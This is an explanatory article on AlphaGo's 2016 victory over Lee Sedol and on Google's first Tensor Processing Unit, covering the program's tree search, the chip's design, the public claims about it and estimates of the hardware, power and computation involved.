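# AlphaGo and the public debut of Google's first TPU in 2016

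## What were AlphaGo and the first TPU, and why did they suit each other?

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, wrote it. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The match took place in Seoul, while the program ran on machines in Google's data centres in the United States. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won a close fifth, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016).

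Those machines contained the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google had designed for its own use and kept secret until May 2016. The TPU does only the arithmetic inside neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. AlphaGo had to run two such networks repeatedly within a limit of two hours per player per game, plus a little overtime.

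### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced the search by considering only a few promising moves in each position and evaluating positions long before the game was over.

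The policy network identifies promising moves. Its input is a stack of 48 grids, each 19 × 19, that record facts such as the colour of each stone and how many empty points adjoin its group. Its output is a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online Go server. It then predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The value network takes almost the same input and returns a single number, an estimate of who will win.

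Monte Carlo tree search ties the two together. The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible moves as its branches. For each move it stores the policy network's probability *P*, a count *N* of how often the search has tried the move, and the average result *Q* of those tries, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). It then runs simulation after simulation, each in four steps:

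1. **Selection.** From the root, the program follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The bonus *u* equals *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + *N*), where *c* is a constant that DeepMind set to 5.
2. **Expansion.** Once the search has tried a move often enough, the program adds the resulting position to the tree and sends it to the policy network for a fresh set of probabilities.
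3. **Evaluation.** The program scores the position at the end of the path in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and a playout, a fast and partly random game from that position to the end, gives a winner. The score is the average of the two.
4. **Backup.** The program works the score into the average *Q* of every move along the path and adds one to each count.

Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. An untried move with a probability of 0.4 has a bonus of 5 × 0.4 × 10 = 20, far more than any possible *Q*, so the search tries it at once. After 40 visits, its bonus is down to about 0.5, and the results now count for as much as the policy network's initial probability. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is safer than playing the move with the highest average because a few freak results can inflate an average.

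Playouts take little computation, though they look crude beside a neural network. The small pattern-matching policy behind them picks a move in two microseconds, while the policy network takes three milliseconds. Playouts also add information that the value network lacks. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its rating fell to 2,416 when it judged positions with playouts alone, and to 2,177 with the value network alone.

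Ordinary processors (CPUs) hold the search tree and run the playouts, while accelerator chips run the neural networks. In the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, the accelerators were graphics processors (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images but also run neural networks well. The program kept adjusting how many visits a move needed before it added the resulting position to the tree, so that new positions joined the policy network's queue only as fast as the GPUs could process them. With faster accelerators, that threshold drops, and the policy network can process more positions in the same thinking time, either further down the main lines of play or across more alternatives to them.

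One of DeepMind's experiments shows how much slow evaluation can hurt play. The team averaged a larger policy network's answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made its predictions more accurate but each evaluation more than eleven times slower. Without search, this network won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's standard one, but inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%.

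The version that played Lee Sedol worked in much the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the differences in DeepMind's October 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*: the value network had learned from better games, both networks were larger, and 48 TPUs replaced the GPUs so that the program could evaluate its networks faster during search. Each layer produced 256 grids of numbers, or planes, instead of 192. If the filters kept their size, each layer needed nearly 1.8 times as much arithmetic, so the larger networks used up part of any gain in chip speed.

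### Training, inference and 8-bit numbers

Training sets a network's weights by showing it millions of examples and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Inference is running the finished network, with its weights fixed, to get an answer. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a later article on the TPU, reports that training takes days and inference takes milliseconds. AlphaGo's networks did only inference during the games in Seoul.

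Inference can work with imprecise numbers. Computers usually train networks in floating point, a format that can represent very large and very small values with many digits. Quantisation replaces each of these numbers with the nearest of 256 evenly spaced levels between a preset minimum and maximum, so each can be stored as an 8-bit integer. If the weights run from −1 to +1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, compare this to asking whether the rain is light or heavy without counting the drops. In their example, quantisation shrinks Inception, an image-recognition network, from 91 to 23 megabytes.

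Training is less forgiving, because a correction much smaller than the gap between two levels would simply vanish in the rounding.

Arithmetic on less precise numbers needs smaller circuits. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's detailed description of the chip, reports that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. A designer who gives up floating point can therefore fit far more multipliers on a chip of the same size.

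### The chip

Google's engineers discussed special chips for the company's data centres as early as 2006, but concluded that the few programs that could use them could run almost for free on spare capacity. That changed with a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks, which would be very expensive with conventional processors. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) put the need higher, at two to three times the company's whole fleet of machines, in their conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

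Google started a crash project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and bought off-the-shelf GPUs for training. The team first tried FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the day. It then designed a custom chip and had it running in data centres in 15 months. Norman Jouppi, the project's senior architect, recalls in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture* that he was hiring the team while work on the chip was already under way, and that the first silicon shipped without any bug fixes.

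Google was in a hurry, so it designed the TPU to work in servers it already had. The chip sits on a card that fits into an ordinary server's hard-disk slot, and the server's own processor sends it instructions one after another. Each server can hold up to four cards.

The chip is built around a grid of 256 × 256 multiply-accumulate units, each holding one 8-bit weight. Input values enter from the left and move across the grid one step per clock tick. Each unit multiplies the incoming value by its weight and adds the product to a running sum that moves down the column. The chip fetches each input value once and uses it in 256 multiplications, which saves power because reading from a large on-chip memory uses much more energy than the arithmetic. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, after the way the heart pumps blood in waves.

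The peak speed follows from the size of the grid and the clock. The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 units, each unit does two operations per tick (one multiplication and one addition), and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second, or 92 TOPS.

The chip reaches this maximum only when every unit has useful work on every clock cycle, and most of Google's own programs fell far short of it.

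### Why a Go network fits

The bottleneck for those programs was memory. The weights of a large network did not fit on the chip, so the chip had to keep fetching them from separate memory chips at 34 gigabytes per second. At that rate, one full grid of 65,536 weights took about 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 clock ticks, to arrive. If the grid had less than 1,350 ticks of work to do with the weights it already held, it sat idle until the next load came in.

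In a fully connected network, where every output depends on every input, each weight is used in one multiplication per example. Google's busiest such network processed 200 examples together, so each load of weights gave the grid only 200 ticks of work, and it sat idle most of the time. AlphaGo's networks are convolutional, which means each layer slides small filters across the board and applies the same weights at every point, since a pattern of stones in one corner means much the same in another. A single Go position therefore uses each weight 361 times. Processing four positions together gives 1,444 ticks of work, just over the break-even point above which arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed.

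Google's published measurements support this. Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip on six of the company's networks and say that one of the two convolutional networks is AlphaGo, but not which. It must be the one with 16 layers, which handles eight examples at a time and uses each byte of weights 2,888 times, because 2,888 is 8 × 361 and a Go board has 361 points. That network came closer to the chip's peak speed than any of the other five.

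The width of the layers also helped. The chip assigns a layer's input planes to the rows of its grid and its output planes to the columns, so a layer with 256 of each fills the grid. AlphaGo's earlier networks, with 192 planes, would have filled a little over half of it. On the 16-layer network, according to the chip's counters, every unit held a useful weight while the grid was working. The match in width may be luck, since programmers and chip designers both favour powers of two such as 256.

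The fit depends on AlphaGo having several positions ready at once. The program that beat Fan Hui sent positions to its GPUs one at a time, to get each answer back as soon as possible. On a TPU, this would leave the grid idle about three quarters of the time. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, used batches of eight.

Even so, eight is a small batch, and the TPU handles small batches well. Voice search and web search have to answer within milliseconds, so Google's engineers left out features that raise a processor's average speed but occasionally cause long delays. In one of their tests, with a limit of about seven milliseconds on nearly all responses, a GPU of the same period reached only 37% of its best throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. Short delays also help a tree search, because each simulation chooses its path from the results already in.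 The longer an evaluation takes, the more simulations start without its result.

Google didn't design the TPU with Go in mind. Jouppi told The Next Platform that the chip "isn't designed for just one neural network model", and Google used it mostly for other kinds of network than AlphaGo's. In July 2016, fully connected networks made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs, and recurrent networks, then common in translation, made up 29%. All convolutional networks, including AlphaGo's, made up 5%.

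## What did Google reveal in May 2016, and what did the match do for the chip?

In March 2016 the public had no reason to think that AlphaGo ran on anything but ordinary hardware, and Google did not correct that impression for two more months. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*, published after the first game, credited the program with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Those figures came from DeepMind's January paper in *Nature* and described the version that had beaten Fan Hui the previous October. After the match, a programmer's blog post, Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, called the GPU an "unsung hero" of computers' rise at Go.

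### The announcement

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, corrected it on 18 May at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, when he said that AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol on TPUs. TechCentral.ie's *Tensor Processing Unit could advance Moore’s Law seven years into the future* (2016) quotes him claiming an order of magnitude more performance per watt than "all commercially available GPUs and FPGAs". Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016) has "orders of magnitude" instead, which would mean a hundredfold or more. The singular is probably right, since Google's official blog post of the same day, Jouppi's *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (2016), also uses it.

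Jouppi wrote in his post that Google had run TPUs in its data centres for more than a year, and that the gain in efficiency was "roughly equivalent to fast-forwarding technology about seven years into the future". His team had applications running on the chip within 22 days of testing the first silicon. Those 22 days were the last part of a 15-month project, but Tom's Hardware's *Google's Big Chip Unveil For Machine Learning* took them as a sign that Google could develop more chips quickly. Jouppi said the TPU was used by Street View, AlphaGo and RankBrain, which helps to rank search results. AlphaGo, he said, could now "think" much faster and look further ahead. A photograph showed server racks from the match. In an emailed statement that Data Center Knowledge printed, Google called the chip the "secret sauce for AlphaGo in Korea".

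The seven-year figure is the tenfold gain converted into time. Jouppi equated seven years with three generations of Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years.

The week after the conference, analyst Kevin Krewell of Tirias Research called Google's claim misleading in TechNewsWorld's *Google's New Custom Chip May Not Live Up to the Hype*. The chip "only works on 8-bit math", he said, and Google was comparing it with year-old processors. Rob Enderle of the Enderle Group objected that Moore's Law is about transistor density, which the TPU did not advance. Patrick Moorhead of Moore Insights & Strategy, who attended the conference, told TechCentral.ie that he did not doubt the figure, because a chip that does one job normally beats a general processor at that job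 by a wide margin. Krewell also accepted that leaving out most functions made the TPU perform like a processor from a couple of generations ahead, but he objected to comparing this with progress in chips generally.

Francisco Martin, chief executive of the machine-learning company BigML, told TechNewsWorld that custom chips for machine learning had never been very successful, partly because standard chips became more powerful every two years.

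### What Google held back

Jouppi gave no speed, wattage, number format or chip count, and did not name the products he had compared with the TPU. He also did not say whether the chip trained networks or only ran them. Ho (2016), in *Google's Tensor Processing Unit* on the hardware site AnandTech, could only guess at the design. Feldman (2016), on the supercomputing site TOP500, could not tell whether Google used the chip mainly for training or for inference. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet has developed a custom chip for running machine learning algorithms* (2016) misstated ten times the performance per watt as ten times the speed, and reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's head of infrastructure, had promised a technical paper for the autumn. The paper came out in April 2017 and answered most of these questions.

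| Missing in May 2016 | Guesses at the time | Google's answer in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | Ten times that of alternatives (SiliconANGLE) | 92 TOPS |
| Power | None | About 40 watts when busy, 75 watts TDP |
| Number format | 16 bits, possibly 8 (Ho); 8 bits or fewer (David Moloney of the chip company Movidius, in Tom's Hardware) | 8-bit integers, or 16-bit at reduced speed |
| Purpose | Unclear (Feldman); inference (Moorhead) | Inference |
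| Size of the chip | Relatively large, judging by its heat sink (Krewell) | At most half the area of Intel's Haswell CPU |
| Rival products | GPUs (Tom's Hardware) | Intel's Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU |

Even then, Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper uses performance per watt as a stand-in for value for money.

### Did the claims hold up?

Google's data centres used both the Haswell CPU and the K80 GPU in 2015. Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with both on six test networks. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU ran 15.3 times as fast as one K80 chip (a K80 card carries two) and 29.2 times as fast as a Haswell. On average, it delivered 30 times as many operations per watt as the K80 and 80 times as many as the Haswell. Its speed advantage over the K80 varied widely, from none on one recurrent network to 60 times on a fully connected one.

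The efficiency figures leave out the host server's power. With the host included, a TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, and 17 to 34 times as much as a Haswell server. These gains are much smaller than the headline range, but still larger than the tenfold gain Google had claimed in 2016.

Google's test conditions also favoured the TPU somewhat. The CPU did nearly all its work in floating point. It ran about 3.5 times faster on the one network for which the engineers wrote 8-bit code. They estimated that the same speed-up on every network would cut the TPU's lead in performance per watt, excluding the host server's power, from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. They also ran the K80 GPU without its boost mode, which raises the clock speed. This mattered less, because boost made the GPU 1.4 times faster on the network they tried but used 1.3 times the power.

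Pichai's word "all" is harder to defend. In November 2015 Nvidia had announced the M4 and M40, accelerators from its newer Maxwell generation, and aimed the M4 at inference. Google tested neither, saying that Maxwell chips lacked the error protection for on-chip memory that it required in its servers. Based on the specifications in The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, both cards offered about one and a half times as much peak arithmetic per watt as the K80 in Google's set-up. That would shrink the TPU's 29-fold lead over the K80 to roughly 19-fold, so the claim of an order of magnitude probably held against Maxwell too.

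### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded on the company's blog on 10 April 2017. *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* (Tyson, 2017) quotes his complaint that Kepler, the K80's generation, dated from 2009 and "was never specifically optimized" for deep learning. Huang pointed to the newer P40, which he said ran inference 26 times as fast as the K80. Google had reported that the TPU was on average 13 times as fast as the K80, with each network weighted equally, so the P40 appeared to be twice as fast as the TPU.

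Nvidia's objection was reasonable, because a comparison with the K80 would have been of little use to a reader choosing hardware in April 2017. The Next Platform agreed that the comparison was not exactly fair. But Google was reporting on the choice it had faced in 2015. The P40 and a smaller card, the P4, were not yet on the market even when Pichai spoke. NVIDIA (2016) listed servers with the P40 as available in October 2016 and the P4 in November.

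The claim of double the speed is weaker than it looks because the two multiples come from different tests. Nvidia measured its 26 on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, while Google's 13 is an average over six networks, four of which did not involve images or game boards. One of Google's six was a version of Inception, a close relative of GoogLeNet, and on it the TPU was also about 26 times as fast as a K80 chip. The P40 and the TPU therefore look roughly level on similar work, although the networks were not identical.

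The P40 also uses more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* lists its TDP as 250 watts, compared with the TPU's 75. Even at twice the speed, it would do 40% less work per watt of TDP. The P4 was a closer match, with a little under half the P40's performance at 75 watts. By Nvidia's reckoning, the company had almost caught up within two years of the TPU's deployment, which gives some support to Martin's warning about standard chips. But Google's engineers estimated in their paper that giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 would triple its speed for about ten more watts.

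### A famous example

For most people, the story was AlphaGo. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, puts the match's audience at more than 200 million, and Google could now tell them that they had watched its chip at work. The Verge's headline, which survives in a copy as The Verge Today's *Google reveals the mysterious custom hardware that powers AlphaGo*, didn't mention search or maps. Electronic Design's *Google Builds Custom Processors for Machine Learning* (2016) opened with Lee's defeat. Data Center Knowledge opened with AlphaGo's earlier win in October 2015, as if the TPU had been behind that too.

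The chip would have interested the industry even without the match. Feldman's 2016 article mentions AlphaGo only in passing and is mostly about what a large customer's decision to design its own chips might mean for Nvidia and Intel. The match added an example that needed no explanation. Few people outside Google knew what RankBrain was, and a gain in performance per watt is hard to picture.

AlphaGo gave a misleading impression of what the TPU was for. Convolutional networks accounted for 5% of TPU use in July 2016, and AlphaGo's network shared that 5% with Inception. That was four months after the match, so the figure doesn't measure AlphaGo's share of Google's TPU capacity in March, but the total number of chips gives a sense of scale. Andy Swing, an engineer on the project, told Gartenberg (2024), in *TPU transformation*, that Google had expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the first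 TPUs but built more than 100,000. AlphaGo used 48 for the match in Seoul, less than 0.05% of that total.

### From secret chip to cloud service

Jouppi's post came closest to explaining the announcement in its last paragraph, where he wrote that Google wanted to make its machine learning innovations available to customers. The company was rebuilding its cloud business at the time, and a chip that no competitor had was a selling point. Hölzle had told *Wired* that the TPU was the first of many chips Google would make, but Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, reported that Google had no plans to supply TPUs to other companies.

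Zak Stone joined Google in 2016, just after the announcement, and founded the programme to rent out TPUs over the internet. He told Gartenberg he knew at once that Google had to find a way to do this. In May 2017, again at I/O, Google announced a second-generation chip, which it offered to customers through its Cloud TPU service from early 2018. The first chip, which AlphaGo had made famous, stayed in Google's own data centres. The new chip could train networks as well as run them. Jouppi recalled that the team had seen the need for a training chip in late 2014, while the first TPU was still being manufactured, because training had become the bottleneck in producing new models. Google linked 256 of the new chips into a single machine.

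### What participants have said since

In his essay marking the match's tenth anniversary in March 2026, Hassabis credits neural networks, search and reinforcement learning for the victory and does not mention the TPU. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on making AlphaGo run efficiently, said in an interview for *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) that the team of about 12 first had to get its models running well on GPUs, and then on "brand-new TPUs".

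The fullest account comes from Jonathan Ross, one of the TPU's designers, who left Google to found the chip company Groq and now works at Nvidia. In July 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that moving AlphaGo to the new chip had made it much stronger. Summaries give different figures for the gain. The one published with Ross (2026), *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*, gives Elo ratings of 3,200 on GPUs and 3,900 on "LPUs", which are Groq's later chips and must be a mistake for TPUs. Podcast Alpha (2026), in *Jonathan Ross on Groq*, puts the gain at more than 300 points for the same model, and Senra's own show notes put it at hundreds of points overnight. A 300-point lead means winning about 85% of games, and a 700-point lead about 98%.

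A second-hand account in HackerNoon's *What is the Language Processing Unit (LPU)?* adds that AlphaGo lost a test game about a month before the match, and that it won by a wide margin after DeepMind moved it to TPUs. This fits Antonoglou's order of events, but he gave no date and mentioned no defeat. Ross also has a stake in this account, since he built Groq on the idea that faster inference makes a model smarter. According to Podcast Alpha, he holds that AlphaGo could not have found Move 37, its celebrated surprise in the second game, without the faster hardware. To test that claim, DeepMind would have to run the same program on GPUs, with the same position and thinking time.

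## Which machines ran AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, and how much did they matter?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on 48 TPUs spread over many machines. Silver and colleagues gave that number in their October 2017 paper, 19 months after the match. By then two other sets of figures were circulating: 1,202 CPUs with 176 GPUs, and 1,920 CPUs with 280 GPUs.

### Where the figures come from

Business Insider reported 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for the Lee match, but those figures belonged to the version that played Fan Hui. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016), which went to press with AlphaGo two games ahead, gives higher figures for the version playing Lee, 1,920 standard processors and 280 graphics chips, without naming a source. Exactly the same numbers appear in DeepMind's January 2016 paper, where they describe the largest set-up on which the team had tested the program. The magazine may well have copied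 them from there, since other journalists were taking figures from the same paper. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, for instance, gives AlphaGo's hardware as 48 CPUs and eight GPUs, which is the paper's single-machine version.

The Economist was wrong about the graphics chips, since Google said in May 2016 that TPUs had powered AlphaGo in the match. AlphaGo could have used 1,920 CPUs alongside its TPUs, but no other evidence supports that number.

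On 11 March, the day after the second game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo was using "roughly same amount of compute power as in Fan Hui match", and that spreading the search over more machines had diminishing returns. His account counts against The Economist's figures, which would have meant about 60% more CPUs and GPUs than in the Fan Hui match.

Whether Hassabis's statement fits 48 TPUs depends on the measure. AlphaGo Lee had about a quarter as many accelerator chips as AlphaGo Fan, and its servers needed about a quarter of the power. But if AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs were K80 chips, like those in Google's data centres, the 48 TPUs had about nine times their peak speed (48 × 92 = 4,416 TOPS, against 176 × 2.8 = 493). Hassabis may have been thinking of machines or CPUs, and he could hardly have mentioned the TPU while Google was still keeping it secret.

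The 2017 paper doesn't give the number of CPUs or machines used alongside the 48 TPUs. The CPUs mattered because AlphaGo Lee still used playouts. Jouppi and colleagues describe a server with two 18-core processors and up to four TPUs. With that design, the 48 TPUs would have needed at least 12 servers, which would have provided 432 processor cores. AlphaGo may have had many more cores on machines without TPUs.

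### Later versions needed far fewer chips

DeepMind rated four versions in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move:

| Version | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs, many machines | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5,185 |

It is unclear which generation of TPU the last two versions used. The Verge reported in May 2017 that AlphaGo Master ran on a single second-generation TPU machine, while the version that beat Lee had used "50 TPUs", presumably 48 rounded up. Master had just beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China.

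According to IT-Sideways (2017), DeepMind said in Wuzhen that the machine used the version of the chip announced at Google I/O. People could easily have confused the two generations, because Google had announced the first at that conference in 2016 and the second there only days before the Ke Jie match.

Two other pieces of evidence point to the first generation. The October 2017 paper doesn't name a generation for either version, but it cites Google's paper on the first chip as its reference for the TPU. Andy Okun also reported from Wuzhen that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told the audience there that Master used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. In *AlphaGo Retiring Only From The Public, Not From Research*, a Go forum member, pookpooi, traced that tenth to a comparison of four TPUs with about 50. The comparison makes most sense if both numbers refer to the same chip.

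Zero is therefore somewhat more likely to have used the first-generation TPU. Master used the second generation, according to the only explicit report. But Master had finished its 60 online games by January 2017, four months before Google announced that generation, so DeepMind may have changed the hardware between those games and the Wuzhen match.

### How much power did AlphaGo use?

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, published a chart of the TDP of each version. AlphaGo Fan stands at just over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee at about 10,000, while the bars for Master and Zero are tiny. The chart comes without workings, but the server figures in Google's TPU paper reproduce it:

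- AlphaGo Lee: 48 TPUs at four per server make 12 servers, and 12 × 861 watts ≈ 10.3 kilowatts.
- AlphaGo Fan: 176 GPUs at eight per server make 22 servers, and 22 × 1,838 watts ≈ 40.4 kilowatts.

The chips alone would total only 3.6 kilowatts for the TPUs and 26.4 kilowatts for the GPUs, so DeepMind evidently counted whole servers. The matching power figures also suggest that each of the 176 GPUs was one K80 chip, or half a K80 card.

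TDP is the power a data centre must be able to supply, and actual consumption is lower. Google measured 384 watts for a busy TPU server and 991 watts for a busy K80 server. At those rates, AlphaGo Lee's 12 servers would have drawn about 4.6 kilowatts and AlphaGo Fan's 22 servers about 21.8 kilowatts.

Mattheij's blog post *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, written just after the match, gave a much higher estimate of about one megawatt, or 50,000 times the 20 watts he allowed for Lee's brain. He thought the contest was as unfair as a race between a runner and a Formula 1 car. But his own inputs give only 440 kilowatts. He took The Economist's count of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and assumed that each of these 2,200 processors used 200 watts.

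Even 440 kilowatts is far too high, mainly because Mattheij treated each "CPU" in DeepMind's paper as a separate 200-watt processor chip. The CPUs account for 384 of the 440 kilowatts. But the paper puts 48 CPUs in a single machine, and an ordinary server has two processor chips, or sometimes four. DeepMind must have been counting cores (the independent processing units inside a chip) or threads (the streams of instructions that a core runs, often two at a time). The paper gives playout speed per "CPU thread", which fits either reading. In Google's Haswell servers, 18 cores share a chip with a TDP of 145 watts, or about eight watts per core, so 1,920 cores would need about 15 kilowatts.

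The same reasoning puts a rough ceiling on AlphaGo Lee's power use. Suppose it had as many CPUs as AlphaGo Fan, 1,202, and each CPU was a full core. The 12 TPU servers would supply 432 of them, and another 22 Haswell servers, at 504 watts each, would supply the rest. The total would be about 21 kilowatts, or roughly 1,100 times the power Lee's brain uses.

### What did extra hardware add?

Silver and colleagues tested the Fan Hui version on eight set-ups, with two seconds per move:

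| Machines | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Many | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Many | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Many | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Many | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, and the next six together added 152. Going from eight GPUs to 176 added another 250. Moving up to the 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs that The Economist reported added only 28, which corresponds to winning about 54% of games. In direct play, the largest set-up won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU one, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 67%, so the true gain could have been zero. DeepMind also changed the number of parallel search threads between some set-ups, which makes the effect of the chips harder to isolate.

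These results bear out Hassabis's remark about diminishing returns. They also support Miles Brundage, then an AI researcher at Arizona State University, who told The Economist that AlphaGo was so far ahead of other Go programs at least partly because of its hardware. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in DeepMind's tests, was rated 1,929 and used no GPUs. AlphaGo was rated about 250 points higher with one GPU and about 960 points higher with eight. Extra hardware therefore helped a great deal when AlphaGo had little of it, but AlphaGo was already using far more than that before it played Lee.

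Judging by DeepMind's tests, the TPUs' extra speed would explain less than a third of the 595-point gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. In those tests, each doubling of the hardware beyond eight GPUs added roughly 42 to 56 points. Nine times the peak speed is a little over three doublings, which would add 130 to 180 points.

This is a rough estimate. It may be too low, because extra machines bring communication delays, whereas a faster chip returns each answer sooner. It may also be too high, because no program runs a chip at peak speed all the time. AlphaGo also had over a minute per move on average in Seoul instead of two seconds, and extra speed probably helps less when the search is already large.

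The rest most likely came from new software. DeepMind enlarged the two networks and trained them for longer. The earlier value network had learned from games that the policy network played without search. The new one learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself with fast searches, a process DeepMind repeated several times.

The largest claim for the chip is a 700-point rating gain, from 3,200 to 3,900, reported in one summary of Jonathan Ross's interview. Those ratings are close to those of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, so the gain probably includes the effect of better networks as well as the faster chip.

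### The case for software

AlphaGo Master's rating was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, although Master had a twelfth as many TPUs. In a more direct comparison, AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training, played the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits used in Seoul. Zero won 100 games to 0 with four TPUs against its opponent's 48.

Silver and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. They trained four networks, one with AlphaGo Lee's design, on the same games and ran each in the same search with five seconds per move. Two design changes made the program stronger without requiring a faster chip. Switching to a residual network, which has many more layers and shortcuts that carry information past some of them, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because the program then had to run only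 one network per position.

AlphaGo Zero's network was strong even without search. When it played the move it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, just 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs.

Silver drew the same conclusion in Wuzhen. "The special thing about it is the algorithm," he told The Verge, rather than the amount of computing power. But he was talking about Master, and DeepMind describes the earlier step differently. In the caption to its power chart, DeepMind attributes AlphaGo's growing efficiency to hardware gains and "more recently algorithmic advances". On that reading, the TPU explains most of the fall from 40 to 10 kilowatts, and better algorithms explain the fall after that. However, the caption is about power and doesn't show how much hardware and algorithms each added to playing strength.

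### Did faster chips make better software possible?

Hardware and software contributions can't be fully separated, because a faster chip makes a larger network practical. DeepMind had already used GPUs to test a policy network with layers as wide as AlphaGo Lee's. Each evaluation took 7.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the standard network. The larger network won 67% of its games against the standard one without search, but 55% inside AlphaGo's search, where its slower speed was a disadvantage.

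The larger network was therefore no worse than the standard one even on GPUs, and DeepMind could have used it without TPUs. But slow evaluation may have reduced the larger network's benefit, and TPUs would have restored part of what was lost. The residual networks in Master and Zero strengthen the argument that TPUs helped. Even the smaller version of Zero had 39 layers in the main body of its network, compared with 12 in each of AlphaGo Lee's two networks. Zero ran this much deeper network on a single machine, and with slower chips it would have searched fewer positions in the same time.

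Faster chips could also have improved the value network by producing more or better self-play games for its training. The 2017 paper doesn't specify which hardware played those games for AlphaGo Lee.

DeepMind warned that ratings from games among its own programs are "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A new version can beat its predecessor almost every time by exploiting its particular mistakes, without improving as much against other opponents. To limit this bias, the team included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculations, but there were few of them. Lee's 4–1 defeat corresponds to a lead of about 240 points for AlphaGo, and one more win for him would have cut that to about 70. The same bias affects the hardware tests, in which AlphaGo also played itself, so the 28 points from the largest set-up may be an overestimate.

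## How much computation did AlphaGo use in play and in training?

DeepMind spent weeks or months training AlphaGo's networks. During a game, AlphaGo's machines ran the finished networks on one position after another. Neither DeepMind nor Google published the total computation for training or play, but figures they did publish, such as chip speeds and network sizes, allow rough estimates.

AlphaGo could have performed at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in two hours of thinking time on 48 TPUs. Training the version that beat Fan Hui took between 6 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10²⁰ operations. DeepMind disclosed too little about the version that beat Lee Sedol to estimate its training computation even to within a factor of ten.

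### How many positions could the TPUs evaluate?

The best evidence on play is AlphaGo's network in Google's TPU paper, the one with 16 layers, which Jouppi and colleagues label CNN0. It has about 8 million weights and applies each of them at all 361 points of the board, so one evaluation takes

8,000,000 × 361 × 2 ≈ 5.8 billion operations.

The factor of two counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it separately.

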